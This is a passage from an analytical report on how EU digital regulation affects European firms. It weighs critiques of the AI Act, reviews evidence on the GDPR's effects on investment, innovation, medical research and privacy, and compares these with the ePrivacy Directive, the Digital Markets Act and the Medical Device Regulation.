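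She is probably right that capital, market size, bankruptcy law and immigration explain more of the gap than digital regulation does. But legislators may still want to address a less important cause if they can do it quickly. The EU amended the AI Act within nine months of the Commission's proposal, while it has been trying to integrate its capital markets since 2015.

### Could strict rules help European companies?

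Defenders of the Act argue that strict rules can create demand as well as costs. The Commission expects people to use more AI if they trust it. Bradford also cites the economist Michael Porter, who proposed that strict rules can push companies to redesign their products, sometimes with gains that exceed the cost of complying. A company that adapts early may also have an advantage when other countries adopt similar rules.

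Bradford's best example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. The example shows that a company can profit from protecting privacy, but it is weaker evidence for regulation because Apple made the change as a business strategy and gained partly by restricting its rivals.

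The argument is more convincing for buyers who have a lot to lose, such as hospitals, than for small employers who choose a CV-screening tool mainly on price.

### The opposite criticism

Other critics think the Act does too little for the people it is meant to protect. They object to the police exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, the national security exemption, and providers' freedom to classify and check most of their own systems.

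These choices matter most for people who can't easily complain. An asylum seeker may never learn that software rated her application as suspicious, and the public cannot see the database entries for AI used in migration. If regulators have few staff and victims know little, a company that breaks the rules may well go unnoticed.

There are arguments for each choice. Outside checks on every high-risk system would be expensive, and there might not be enough qualified bodies to do them. Police may need facial recognition to find a kidnapped child. But these arguments support limited exceptions, and they hold only if authorities check that companies and police stay within the limits.

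In July 2025, 52 experts, academics and organisations opposed any delay or reopening of the Act. They included European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of groups that campaign for digital rights. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argued that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. This criticism was reasonable because the business letters relied heavily on predictions. But nobody had good evidence of the high-risk rules' benefits either, because the rules had not started to apply. EDRi's members would not have to pay most of the compliance costs.

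The Act could be both too burdensome and too weakly enforced. An honest start-up might spend a large part of its budget on testing and documentation, while a careless competitor wrongly exempts its product and nobody checks. The start-up would then lose customers to the cheaper product. Bradford acknowledges a similar danger with the GDPR, which at worst could impose costs without protecting privacy if authorities fail to enforce it. Better enforcement would help both the start-up and the people affected by the competitor's product.

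### What evidence would test these claims?

The table lists some results that would make each claim more or less believable. The last two rows do the same for claims made by the Act's defenders and by those who think it is too weak.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs hit small firms hardest | Small providers abandon high-risk products while large ones stay | Small providers keep their share of these markets |
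| Uncertainty deters investors | Start-ups with unclear legal status lose funding, then recover once guidelines are final | Start-ups with clear and unclear status raise money equally easily |
| Founders and researchers leave | Departures rise most among firms that the Act affects | Firms with few or no duties lose people just as fast |
| Companies withhold products | The EU gets later or weaker versions than nearby countries because of duties in the Act | Delays are similar elsewhere, or other laws cause them |
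| Model rules handicap European developers | European developers keep models just below the compute thresholds or stop developing them | European developers cross the thresholds and keep pace with foreign competitors |
| Overlap makes other problems worse | Meeting several laws together costs more than the sum of meeting each alone | Companies can reuse most of their work for one law under the others |
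| Rules build trust and demand | Cautious buyers adopt regulated AI faster once the duties apply | Buyers ignore compliance and choose on price |
| The Act protects people too little | Inspections find many providers that wrongly exempted themselves | Inspections find few, and authorities act on complaints |

Nobody can run most of these tests yet, because the main high-risk duties start in December 2027. Expectations can affect investment before then, but changes in investment also have other causes. A fall in European AI funding would be weak evidence that the Act was the cause if funding fell equally in America.

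Comparing the EU with Britain or Switzerland would help measure the Act's effect, because both are nearby and neither has the Act. But many British and Swiss companies sell to EU customers and have to follow the Act for those sales. If the Act also discouraged British start-ups, the comparison would understate its effect.

Slow-changing causes such as bankruptcy law are easier to separate from the effects of a new law, because they can explain why Europe was already behind but not why firms covered by the law would suddenly do worse than similar firms outside it. Researchers can already look for such a change after the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Vance's claim that small technology firms were leaving EU markets was also about the GDPR.

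## What did the GDPR do to European firms?

The GDPR probably reduced American investment in European start-ups and led some German firms to sell fewer entirely new products. Other well-known findings, such as the claim that it drove a third of apps out of Google's app store, have serious flaws. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review by Martin and von Grafenstein from February 2026, rejects several of the most quoted studies but still concludes that the law has harmed European innovation on balance.

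### What the law demands

The GDPR covers almost anything an organisation does with information about a person, from collecting it to analysing or sharing it. Each use needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. The organisation must state its purpose in advance, collect no more data than it needs, and keep the data secure. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, or take it to another company. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but most of the 1,279 fines made public by September 2022 were €10,000 or less (Johnson, 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*).

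Few of these rules were entirely new in 2018. The EU had had a data protection directive since 1995, but authorities enforced it weakly and many firms could ignore parts of it. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the effect of moving from a looser privacy law to a stricter one, not the effect of having a privacy law at all.

### How researchers measure its effect

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Europe with the change elsewhere. If Europe had 100 venture capital deals a month both before and after the GDPR, while the number in the United States grew, this method would estimate that the GDPR reduced the number of European deals.

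| | Deals a month before | Deals a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| United States | 200 | 230 | +15% |

If European deals had followed the American trend, they would have risen by 15%, from 100 to 115. They stayed at 100, so the estimated effect of the GDPR is a 13% drop, which is the 15 missing deals divided by 115. A "drop" in a study of this kind may therefore only mean that Europe grew more slowly than the comparison group.

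The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before the law, but a later shock could still have affected only one of them. The GDPR started to apply throughout the EU on 25 May 2018, so researchers can't compare countries that adopted it early with countries that adopted it late. If something else changed Europe's position relative to America around that time, the estimate includes that effect too.

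The law can also affect the comparison group. In the example, suppose that without the GDPR both markets would have grown by 10%, to 110 deals in Europe and 220 in America, and that the law led investors to move ten deals from Europe to America. Europe then lost ten of 110 deals, or 9%. The method still gives 13%, because it counts the ten deals both as a European loss and as American growth. If American companies also follow the GDPR, the method can instead underestimate Europe's loss, because those companies lose deals too.

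Two further problems are specific to privacy law. Many firms did not comply on time, so a small effect may only mean that they ignored the rules. The GDPR also removes some of the data researchers would use to study it. Johnson describes a study with Goldberg and Shriver in which the page views and sales that websites recorded for European users fell by about 12%. Part of that fall came from people who still visited the sites and bought things but refused tracking, so their activity was not recorded. The researchers could only conclude that the real fall was at least about 0.5%.

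### Did investors pull back?

The strongest evidence of harm concerns venture capital. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared technology ventures in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, using two commercial databases covering January 2014 to April 2019. According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for ventures that relied more on data. Companies selling to consumers also lost more deals than those selling to businesses.

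This pattern makes the GDPR a plausible cause, because the law should worry investors most when a company is young and depends on consumers' data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a boom confined to America probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Press reports and think tanks have quoted larger numbers. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) put the fall at "more than 50 percent", based on an early draft of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018). The draft had only about four months of data from after the law took effect. In that data, EU ventures had 17.6% fewer weekly deals and raised 39.6% less per deal, both relative to American ventures. ITIF probably combined the two (0.824 × 0.604 ≈ 0.50), but its headline claim left out that the fall was relative to America. The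 amount per deal is also an unreliable measure because a few huge deals dominate it. The average deal in the draft's data was worth about $22 million, while the median EU deal was worth $1.42 million. AdExchanger's article on the 2021 paper, *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*, gave a fall of 36%, ten points more than the paper's main estimate for the number of deals.

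In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) extended the data to the end of 2019 and examined which investors had pulled back. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group, and the amount invested in them fell by 13.2%. For deals led by European investors, the declines were 13.0% and 4.5%, but the statistical evidence for these two figures is weak. American investors pulled back most from data-related ventures and from those that had never raised money before. They also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, perhaps because a local partner understood the new rules better.

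The effect seems to have shrunk as investors got used to the law. EU deals involving American investors were down by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but by only about 15% at the end of 2019. The researchers estimate the lost investment at more than $1.58 billion a year, which is a lot for young companies but small next to Europe's overall shortage of venture capital. By the paper's figures, European venture funds have raised about $794 billion less than American ones since 2013, or roughly $70 billion a year. The two amounts measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the GDPR explains a few per cent of the funding gap at most.

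Some of the gap might have opened without the GDPR. A venture counted as data-related if its keywords included "AI", and Martin and von Grafenstein note that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated. But European and American deals moved closely together until about May 2018, and a gradual AI boom doesn't explain very well why they diverged then.

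Jia and Wagman declared support from the Data Catalyst Institute for the 2025 paper. For the 2018 draft, Wagman declared support from Data Catalyst, and both declared support from the NET Institute. Outside funding is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. Martin and von Grafenstein cite three papers on investment in the EU, all from overlapping teams, and treat the size of the effect as still unconfirmed.

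### Apps, websites and small firms

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) produced probably the most quoted finding about the GDPR and innovation. They found that about a third of apps left Google's Play Store around 2018 and that the number of new apps halved. They also surveyed German app developers, and estimated that consumers were worse off because useful apps never appeared.

Johnson describes the Play Store study as a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the store at the time could have affected its results. Kollnig and Binns pointed out that Google had changed its review process and was deliberately removing low-quality apps. Apple's App Store had no similar wave of departures, although its developers faced the same law, which is particularly hard to explain if the GDPR was the main cause. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue,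 so the GDPR gave most developers little reason to withdraw an app worldwide. Martin and von Grafenstein find these objections serious. The law may still have put off some developers, but the figures of a third and a half are poor estimates of how many.

Research on websites gives better evidence that the law favoured large companies. Most websites load tools from outside suppliers, for example to sell advertising or count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer of these tools just after the GDPR took effect. Sites tended to keep their larger suppliers, so the market became more concentrated. By the end of 2018 the number of tools had largely recovered, although sites still used about 6% fewer advertising tools.

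The same pattern appeared again after an update to the advertising industry's consent system in autumn 2020 and after a French enforcement deadline in April 2021, so the first, short-lived change is less likely to have been a coincidence. Peukert and colleagues also found that concentration rose. The likely reason is that sharing data with any supplier became riskier, so websites dropped the suppliers they needed least, which were often small.

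Several studies of company accounts also point to uneven harm. Koski and Valmari compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms from 2014 to 2018 and found no clear effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9% reduction in data-intensive sectors such as banking and telecoms. Their data include only the first seven months of the GDPR, when one-off costs such as rewriting contracts were probably at their highest. In Britain, Koutroumpis and colleagues found that industries under closer scrutiny from the privacy regulator had 12% fewer new firms and 13% more closures than others. Comparing industries within Britain avoids the need for a suitable foreign country, but regulators may pick industries that already have problems.

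### Effects outside Europe

The GDPR applies to foreign companies that target people in the EU, and some of them reacted more strongly than European companies did. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg looked at websites as a French visitor would see them and found that foreign sites with few European visitors had cut their suppliers more than sites that mainly served Europeans. One explanation is the size of the possible fines. A company that has a turnover of €1 billion and earns 2% of it in the EU takes in €20 million a year there but could be fined up to €40 million, so it has good reason to be careful or to leave the EU market.

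Some of the GDPR's benefits and costs spread outside Europe. Websites aimed mainly at Europeans also reduced their use of outside suppliers for American visitors, presumably because running one version of the site was easier. Kircher and Foerderer found that American app start-ups had slightly more closures and slightly fewer venture deals than American makers of business software. These findings are evidence of the Brussels effect, and they make American firms an imperfect comparison group.

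### Did firms use less data?

Demirer and colleagues studied European and American customers of Microsoft's cloud service. By the GDPR's second year, European firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing power than American firms, relative to earlier trends. They estimated that it had raised the cost of storing data by about 20%.

Total European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, according to a figure that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, but American use grew faster. European firms therefore fell behind American ones by a quarter rather than cutting their use by that much. Martin and von Grafenstein object mainly to the 20% figure. Demirer and colleagues derived it from the fact that storage fell behind more than computing did, assuming that the GDPR makes storing data more expensive but not computing with it, but the law regulates both.

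Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt that the GDPR caused the gap. The biggest falls were among manufacturers, at 40% for storage and 32% for computing, although software and service companies usually handle more personal data. Manufacturers may have had more data they could do without, while a software company can't easily delete what its product depends on, but the study doesn't establish this. The American AI boom, which needs a lot of cloud computing, is a strong alternative explanation and could account for much of the difference.

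Johnson presents the same cloud figures as rare evidence that the GDPR achieved its aim of reducing data processing. If the AI boom caused the gap, the figures are weak evidence for both the privacy gain and the cost to firms.

### Fewer new products, or different ones?

The most careful study of innovation, *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023), found no fall in total innovation. It used an annual survey of German companies, with data on 6,190 firms from 2011 to 2020. In 2019 the survey asked managers whether data protection rules had helped or hindered their innovation over the previous three years. About 32% of firms in the sample reported a negative effect and 4% a positive one. The study compared these firms with similar ones that reported no effect.

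Affected firms' total sales from new products did not change significantly after 2018, and neither did their savings from new production methods. But the share of sales from incremental innovations (products new to the firm that competitors already offered) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical innovations (products no competitor in the market had offered) fell by 0.9 points.

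Radical innovations made up 2.0% of the affected firms' sales from 2018 to 2020. By this estimate, the share would have been about 2.9% without the GDPR, so the fall of 0.9 percentage points cut it by nearly a third. Martin and von Grafenstein nevertheless call the effects small. The loss was statistically significant only among firms with fewer than 20 employees and firms less than 16 years old.

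Blind and colleagues think the GDPR forced firms to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but used up resources they needed for novel ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest a less favourable explanation, that firms might have redesigned products to comply with the law and reported them as innovations, even if customers would not pay more for them. This would explain the study's puzzling finding that firms calling the GDPR an obstacle also sold more incremental innovations. Sales figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

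The study has two strengths. The two groups of firms followed similar trends before 2018, and tests that treated the law as if it had arrived in 2014 or 2016 found no effect. Its main weakness is that managers decided which group their own firm belonged to. A manager whose new product had failed might have been more likely to blame data protection. The comparison also misses any effect that the GDPR had on all German firms equally.

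Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR led to more research and patents on compliance technology but left the total number of patents unchanged. In a separate study of AI, they found that after 2017 European companies filed 1.6% more patents for methods that need little data and 1.5% fewer for methods that need a lot, such as deep learning. Total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1% after 2018. These changes are tiny compared with America's lead in both kinds of AI, and the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

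### What German companies say

The GDPR looks more harmful in surveys than in sales and patent data. Bitkom, the digital industry association, has asked German companies every year whether the GDPR made them abandon an innovation project or not start one. In 2019, 14% said it had. Since 2020 the share has been between 56% and 100%, according to figures Martin and von Grafenstein collected.

Firms were less critical in a 2019 survey by the economic research institute ZEW. In that survey, 35% said the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said it had helped, and 40% saw no effect. Both organisations have also surveyed firms about AI.

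| | Earlier survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom: GDPR obstructed the company's use of AI | 34% (2022/2023) | 52% |
| ZEW: GDPR hindered or prevented the use of AI | 13% (2020) | 24% |

The direction is consistent, though Bitkom's figure for 2024 is more than twice ZEW's. ZEW's lower figure is more convincing. Bitkom lobbies for lighter rules, and an answer that reaches 100% in some years is hard to take at face value. ZEW has less at stake in the result, and it surveyed firms in the information economy, where the GDPR should matter more than elsewhere.

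Part of the rise may reflect the spread of AI, because a company that doesn't use AI can't run into a legal problem with it. Of the firms in Bitkom's survey that felt obstructed, about half said the GDPR made it harder to train models with enough data, but 44% also said the law provided legal certainty. Such yes-or-no questions also don't measure the size of the effect, since a company could answer "yes" whether it delayed a project by a week or cancelled it.

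### Medical research

Medical researchers have complained about the GDPR more than most, and their complaints are plausible because the law gives extra protection to health data, which clinical trials need. One Nordic research group reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on its research. Scientists at a large German university hospital shared very little of their study data, although they wanted to share it and politicians urged them to.

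The largest estimate comes from the Finnish institute ETLA. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) covers the pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies among the world's biggest spenders on research from 2013 to 2023. Koski estimates that four years after a strict privacy law took effect, companies subject to it were spending about 39% less on research. Smaller companies and those without foreign branches cut more, and industries that depend less on data showed no comparable effect.

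The differences between industries and companies fit a privacy explanation, but 39% is hard to accept as the effect of the GDPR. The study combines the GDPR with Japanese and South Korean laws, so the figure doesn't isolate the GDPR's effect. By 2022, the fourth year after the GDPR, the pandemic could also have affected European and American drug companies very differently. Industry figures in the same paper show that pharmaceutical research spending rose by 68% in Europe and 85% in the United States between 2010 and 2022. These figures make such a large loss surprising, but they don't disprove the estimate, because they cover a longer period and count spending by location rather than by company.

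Another study, by Yom-Tov and Ofran, concluded that clinical trials had moved to countries with weaker privacy laws. Martin and von Grafenstein identify three flaws in it. The study grouped EU members with countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate, many of which did not adopt the GDPR. It fitted a single straight trend to years when the number of trials had fluctuated a lot. And it did not adjust for Covid, although its data ran until July 2021. The number of trials fell in the "adequate" countries but only levelled off in the EU, the opposite of what one would expect if the GDPR were responsible.

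Europe's share of the world's commercial clinical trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, but the GDPR applied only from 2018, and trials were expanding in Asia. National rules matter too. A Finnish study found that a 2020 national law on reusing health data reduced research using medical registries, but the GDPR did not. Other researchers thought that the way Dutch and Austrian authorities applied the GDPR made clinical data easier to share than in Germany.

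### Who gained?

Some companies did well under the GDPR. Cao and Kretschmer studied large American financial companies and found that those with more European business, and so more exposure to the law, later invested more in AI and produced more AI innovations that raised revenue. Cao and Kretschmer argue that the GDPR forced these companies to organise their data, which they had been putting off, and that AI also needs well-organised data.

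The argument is plausible, but the study covers only 11 companies, which are some of the richest in the world and can use data under looser American rules outside Europe. A German engineering firm with 80 employees would struggle to turn compliance into an advantage.

The law also created a market for privacy software, such as tools that track consent or find a customer's data when she asks for it. By 2023 there were 368 suppliers, almost eight times as many as in 2017, according to an industry count that Johnson cites, but American companies dominate the market. Martin and Ebbers, in an earlier study, attribute this to the Brussels effect, which created strong demand for these tools in North America. In Europe, limited demand, fragmented markets and weak venture funding made it hard for suppliers to grow.

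Established companies could sometimes collect more data than before. When a large European telecoms company asked its customers for consent again, the share who agreed to some use of their data rose from 57% to 72%, and the company's sales also rose. But only 4.7% agreed to share their location, and only 3.5% agreed to let the company pass their data to others. A start-up with no customers of its own often depends on data from other companies, so such refusals hurt it much more than they hurt the telecoms company.

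### Did people get more privacy?

The GDPR somewhat reduced online tracking. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, counted trackers, the pieces of code that record what visitors do on a website. Before the GDPR, the websites subject to it had on average 7.35 more trackers than those in the comparison group. Afterwards, they had 3.40 more. The paper estimates that the websites subject to the GDPR would have averaged 26.71 trackers without the law. They averaged 22.77, about 15% fewer.

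As with venture capital, this was a fall relative to a trend. The number of trackers on European sites kept rising, but more slowly, and Martin and von Grafenstein note that other sites had already begun to catch up in January 2018. On European news sites, the number of cookies from outside companies fell from about 87 to 32 in May 2018, then rose back to about 58. Many websites still use consent boxes that steer people towards agreeing, and regulators have mostly tolerated this.

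People who care about tracking can now avoid much of it, and between 5% and 15% of users refuse consent. The law also seems to have improved security, since demand for cybersecurity staff rose by 52% in the British industries the regulator watched most closely. But it is hard to tell whether data breaches have fallen, because the GDPR also makes companies report breaches they might not have disclosed before.

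### Why the critics still see a net loss

Martin and von Grafenstein expected modest effects at most, but changed their minds as they read the evidence. They accept that there was a shift away from radical innovation and a small fall in AI patents, and they give some weight to the investment studies. The survey results are consistent with these findings. Martin and von Grafenstein found only a few benefits, and American companies seem to have received the largest. They also argue that the GDPR may have harmed medical research despite the lack of good data, because many researchers describe the same obstacles.

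This is a reasonable judgment about the direction of the effect but a much weaker guide to its size, because the more reliable estimates are mostly small and end around 2020 or 2021. The evidence that the harm has grown since then comes largely from Bitkom's surveys, which can't show cause and effect.

Martin, a political scientist, would loosen the rules on collecting and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the GDPR's text already allows much of what researchers want to do, and blames legal uncertainty and a German tendency to avoid any risk. Six years after the GDPR took effect, nearly 80% of German companies had not fully implemented it, and about as many called legal uncertainty a major problem. The studies can't show who is right, because they measure the combined effect of the law's text and the way authorities and companies apply it.

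### What is solid, and what is missing?

The best-supported finding is that the GDPR was harder on small and young firms than on large ones. It appears in studies of investment, website suppliers and German product sales, which used different data and methods. There is also good evidence that American investors put in less money in the first year and a half, although the size of the drop is uncertain. The evidence is weak for the mass disappearance of apps, the 20% rise in the cost of data and the 39% fall in drug companies' research spending. For AI, there are small changes in patents up to 2021 and a rising number of complaints, but no good estimate of how much development Europe lost.

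Researchers have also measured costs to firms far more thoroughly than benefits to people, partly because databases record deals and sales but not the embarrassing medical details that companies decided not to collect. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR increased people's trust in organisations that collect data, and that study found no increase. In annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020, neither awareness of privacy nor the students' sense of control over their data rose.

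Johnson's review includes only one estimate of what the new rights are worth to people. Sobolewski and Paliński surveyed Polish university students before the law applied and used their choices between hypothetical services to value four GDPR rights at €6.50 per person per month. If all of the EU's roughly 450 million people valued the rights as highly, the total would be about €35 billion a year. That is many times the estimated loss of American venture capital, though that loss is only one of the law's costs. Students in one country may not be typical, and people often say they would pay more for privacy than they really do. But even a tenth of that total would be €3.5 billion a year, which is too much to leave out when judging whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

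## How well do earlier EU digital rules predict the AI Act's effects?

The GDPR's record gives a fair idea of which companies will find the AI Act hardest to comply with, but it is a poor guide to how much the Act will cost Europe. The GDPR restricts data that almost every organisation uses, while the AI Act's heaviest duties concern how companies design and test a limited range of products. The EU's laws on online tracking, large platforms and medical devices each resemble the AI Act in ways that the GDPR does not.

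### The GDPR and the AI Act compared

| | GDPR | AI Act | AI Act's likely effect, compared with the GDPR's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nearly every organisation | Heavy duties only for listed uses and the most capable models | Smaller across the economy |
| What it restricts | Personal data, which many products need | The design, testing and documentation of some products | Different in kind |
| Fixed costs | Records, data audits, consent systems | Quality management, technical file, conformity assessment | Larger for each provider covered |
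| Clarity | Broad principles, but firms know the law covers them | Broad requirements, and many firms don't know if they are covered | Larger until standards and guidelines are ready |
| Enforcement | National authorities, with a lead authority for each multinational | AI Office for models, national authorities for most systems | Different in kind |
| Maximum fine for a firm with €4 million in turnover | €20 million | €120,000 for most breaches, €280,000 for banned practices | Smaller |

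The GDPR reached almost the whole economy because any employer with a payroll holds personal data, but most companies will never sell a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Applying an average effect from the GDPR to AI therefore requires knowing what share of AI investment goes to start-ups with heavy duties. Suppose the AI Act cut investment in those start-ups by 20% and did not affect the others. If they received 15% of all AI investment, the total would fall by 3%. If they received 58%, the top of appliedAI's range for business systems, it would fall by nearly 12%.

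Under the GDPR, a project can fail because people refuse consent or because the company has no way to ask them. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of a looser Californian privacy law that limited trade in data. Afterwards, voice AI companies did better if they already had plenty of their own data. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, link lower AI patenting in GDPR countries to inventors' worries about access to personal data. The AI Act seldom takes data away from developers, so it is more likely to make products more expensive and delay their release.

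The evidence from earlier EU rules that applies best to the AI Act is on fixed compliance costs. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviews 31 studies. In one, which covered more than 6,000 websites, smaller sites lost 10% to 21% of their visits and popular sites lost 2% to 9%. The AI Act could be even harder on small providers, because a firm can buy a ready-made consent tool but not a technical file, which has to describe its specific product. The Act's simplified quality management system for small firms should offset some of this burden.

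Vague rules did damage under the GDPR when combined with high fines and cautious managers. Martin and von Grafenstein mention economists at a European public institution who had to limit their automatic collection of online prices in case they picked up personal data from product reviews. The GDPR offered codes of conduct and certification as ways to gain legal certainty, but authorities made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone used them. Harmonised standards play a similar role in the AI Act, and they will need to be ready on time and practical for small firms.

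Small firms have less to fear from the AI Act's fines because the ceiling is much lower for them. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation in court, according to Johnson, and the AI Act has no equivalent. But an authority can order a provider to withdraw a high-risk system, which could be worse than any fine for a company with only one product.

### When the EU restricted online tracking

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 required websites to tell visitors about tracking and let them refuse it. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker measured the law's effect on advertising using survey answers from 3.3 million people about 9,596 banner-ad campaigns in Europe and elsewhere. Visitors were randomly assigned to see each ad or not, so the difference in stated intention to buy between the two groups showed how well the ad worked. Goldfarb and Tucker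 compared this difference before and after the law, in European countries and in others.

European ads became about 65% less effective than expected from the trend elsewhere. The drop was greatest on general sites such as news pages, where the topic reveals little about what a reader might buy. Ads on foreign websites remained effective for European visitors, so a change in European tastes is an unlikely explanation.

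Random exposure to the ads gives the study a stronger design than most GDPR studies have. However, it measured what people said they would buy, and banner ads persuade few people to begin with, so a 65% loss of effectiveness doesn't mean a 65% loss of sales.

The result shows how much a law can harm a product by restricting something it depends on. The AI Act has few such restrictions. One is the ban on scraping faces, which could hurt a facial recognition company more than any paperwork. The 65% figure isn't relevant to the Irish firm with the CV-screening tool.

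### Rules that apply only to the largest platforms

Yun presents the GDPR as a warning and has similar doubts about the Digital Markets Act (DMA). But the DMA applies only to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that many businesses need to reach their customers, so smaller firms might gain from it. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers, including Apple, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet. Since March 2024, the first to be designated have had to ask people before combining their data from different services, and to stop favouring their own services in rankings. They must also open their systems to some rival services and let users remove pre-installed apps.

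The Digital Markets Act's clearest success so far is in web browsers. It requires Apple and Google to show many phone users a screen for choosing a browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. From the 15th month onwards, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on Apple devices than it would have been without the screens, but only 12% higher on Android. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Google mostly showed it to people setting up a new device. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. The data cover only Firefox, so they can't show where the new users came from.

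Smaller travel companies also gained after Google removed its own flight-search box from EU results and added links to airlines and comparison sites. *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares four EU countries with Britain and the United States. Low-cost airlines received 14% to 28% more visits from unpaid search results on desktop computers, and smaller comparison sites received up to 28.9% more. The largest comparison sites and the big national airlines gained little or nothing. More visits should lead to more bookings, but the traffic figures don't measure bookings.

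Use of online maps changed much less. Pape and Rossi's *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* found that searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% after Google stopped linking the map in its desktop search results to Google Maps. Total visits to Google Maps stayed the same and Bing Maps gained nothing, so users took an extra step to reach the service they already preferred. Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn's *Remedies for Self Preferencing* (2026) simulated the effect of Google's changes on clicks and also found it modest.

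There is less evidence that users save money. An Apple-commissioned study found that app developers were paying Apple commissions ten percentage points lower, but it found little evidence of lower prices for consumers, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU regulation fails to provide economic benefits for consumers, study shows* (2025). Apple has an interest in that conclusion, though lower commissions would still help developers. Bauer and Pandya (2025), in *What About Us?*, concluded from a survey that the law had improved neither affordability nor privacy, but consumers can't know what prices would have been without the law.

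Estimates of the DMA's total cost are too uncertain to be very useful. CCIA, a technology industry association, put the harm at up to €114 billion a year in *EU Regulators Must Address DMA's Wider Economic Impact* (2025). In *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact*, Feasey, Monti and de Streel (2026) point out that the estimates start at €8.5 billion and depend heavily on assumptions. They also think the public evidence is too limited to judge the law either way. The European Commission is more positive about its own law. It notes, for example, that more than 40 companies, mostly small or mid-sized, use the law's data-transfer rights in their products.

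The AI Act includes a smaller duty of this kind, which requires model developers to give information to firms such as the Irish one. The browser study suggests that a right to this information could help those firms a lot or very little, depending on how the large company complies.

### What happened to medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is the closest precedent for AI that needs an outside check before sale. It has applied since May 2021 and set stricter requirements for the evidence that manufacturers must produce. It also required new certificates for many devices already on sale. Notified bodies issue these certificates, as they do under the AI Act.

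Medical device certification has been slow. New certificates took 13 to 18 months in 48% of cases and longer in another 22%, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports that Team-NB's members had received 25,978 applications and issued 13,953 certificates by the end of 2025. The difference overstates the number of applications still waiting, because notified bodies also reject some.

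A shortage of assessors only partly explains how long medical device certification takes. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that manufacturers accounted for an average of 58% of the time a certificate took. *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices* reports that three-quarters of notified bodies said the submissions they received were at most half complete. These figures come from the assessors, who have a reason to blame their customers. Even if the figures are right, manufacturers may be sending incomplete files because the requirements are hard to understand.

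Some companies responded by selling less in Europe. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* surveyed 35 makers of health software:

- six had cancelled a launch because of the MDR;
- eight had dropped an existing product;
- six were withdrawing a product from the EU while selling it elsewhere;
- ten were at least considering closing down.

The sample of 35 is small, and companies with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But there are similar signs among larger firms. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* cites an industry estimate that large manufacturers now choose the EU for a first launch nearly 50% less often. It also reports that major American manufacturers have withdrawn some wrist, thumb and elbow implants from Europe.

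A European Commission evaluation indicated that the MDR has also made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would set time limits for assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The reform would also change the AI Act's list of product laws, so the rules for medical AI may change again before they apply in August 2028.

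This experience is barely relevant to the Irish firm's tool, which doesn't need a notified body. It is much more relevant to a surgical robot, because the AI Act requires the robot's assessors to examine more, such as training data and human oversight. If few assessors understand machine learning, the queue could grow even if the number of products stays the same.

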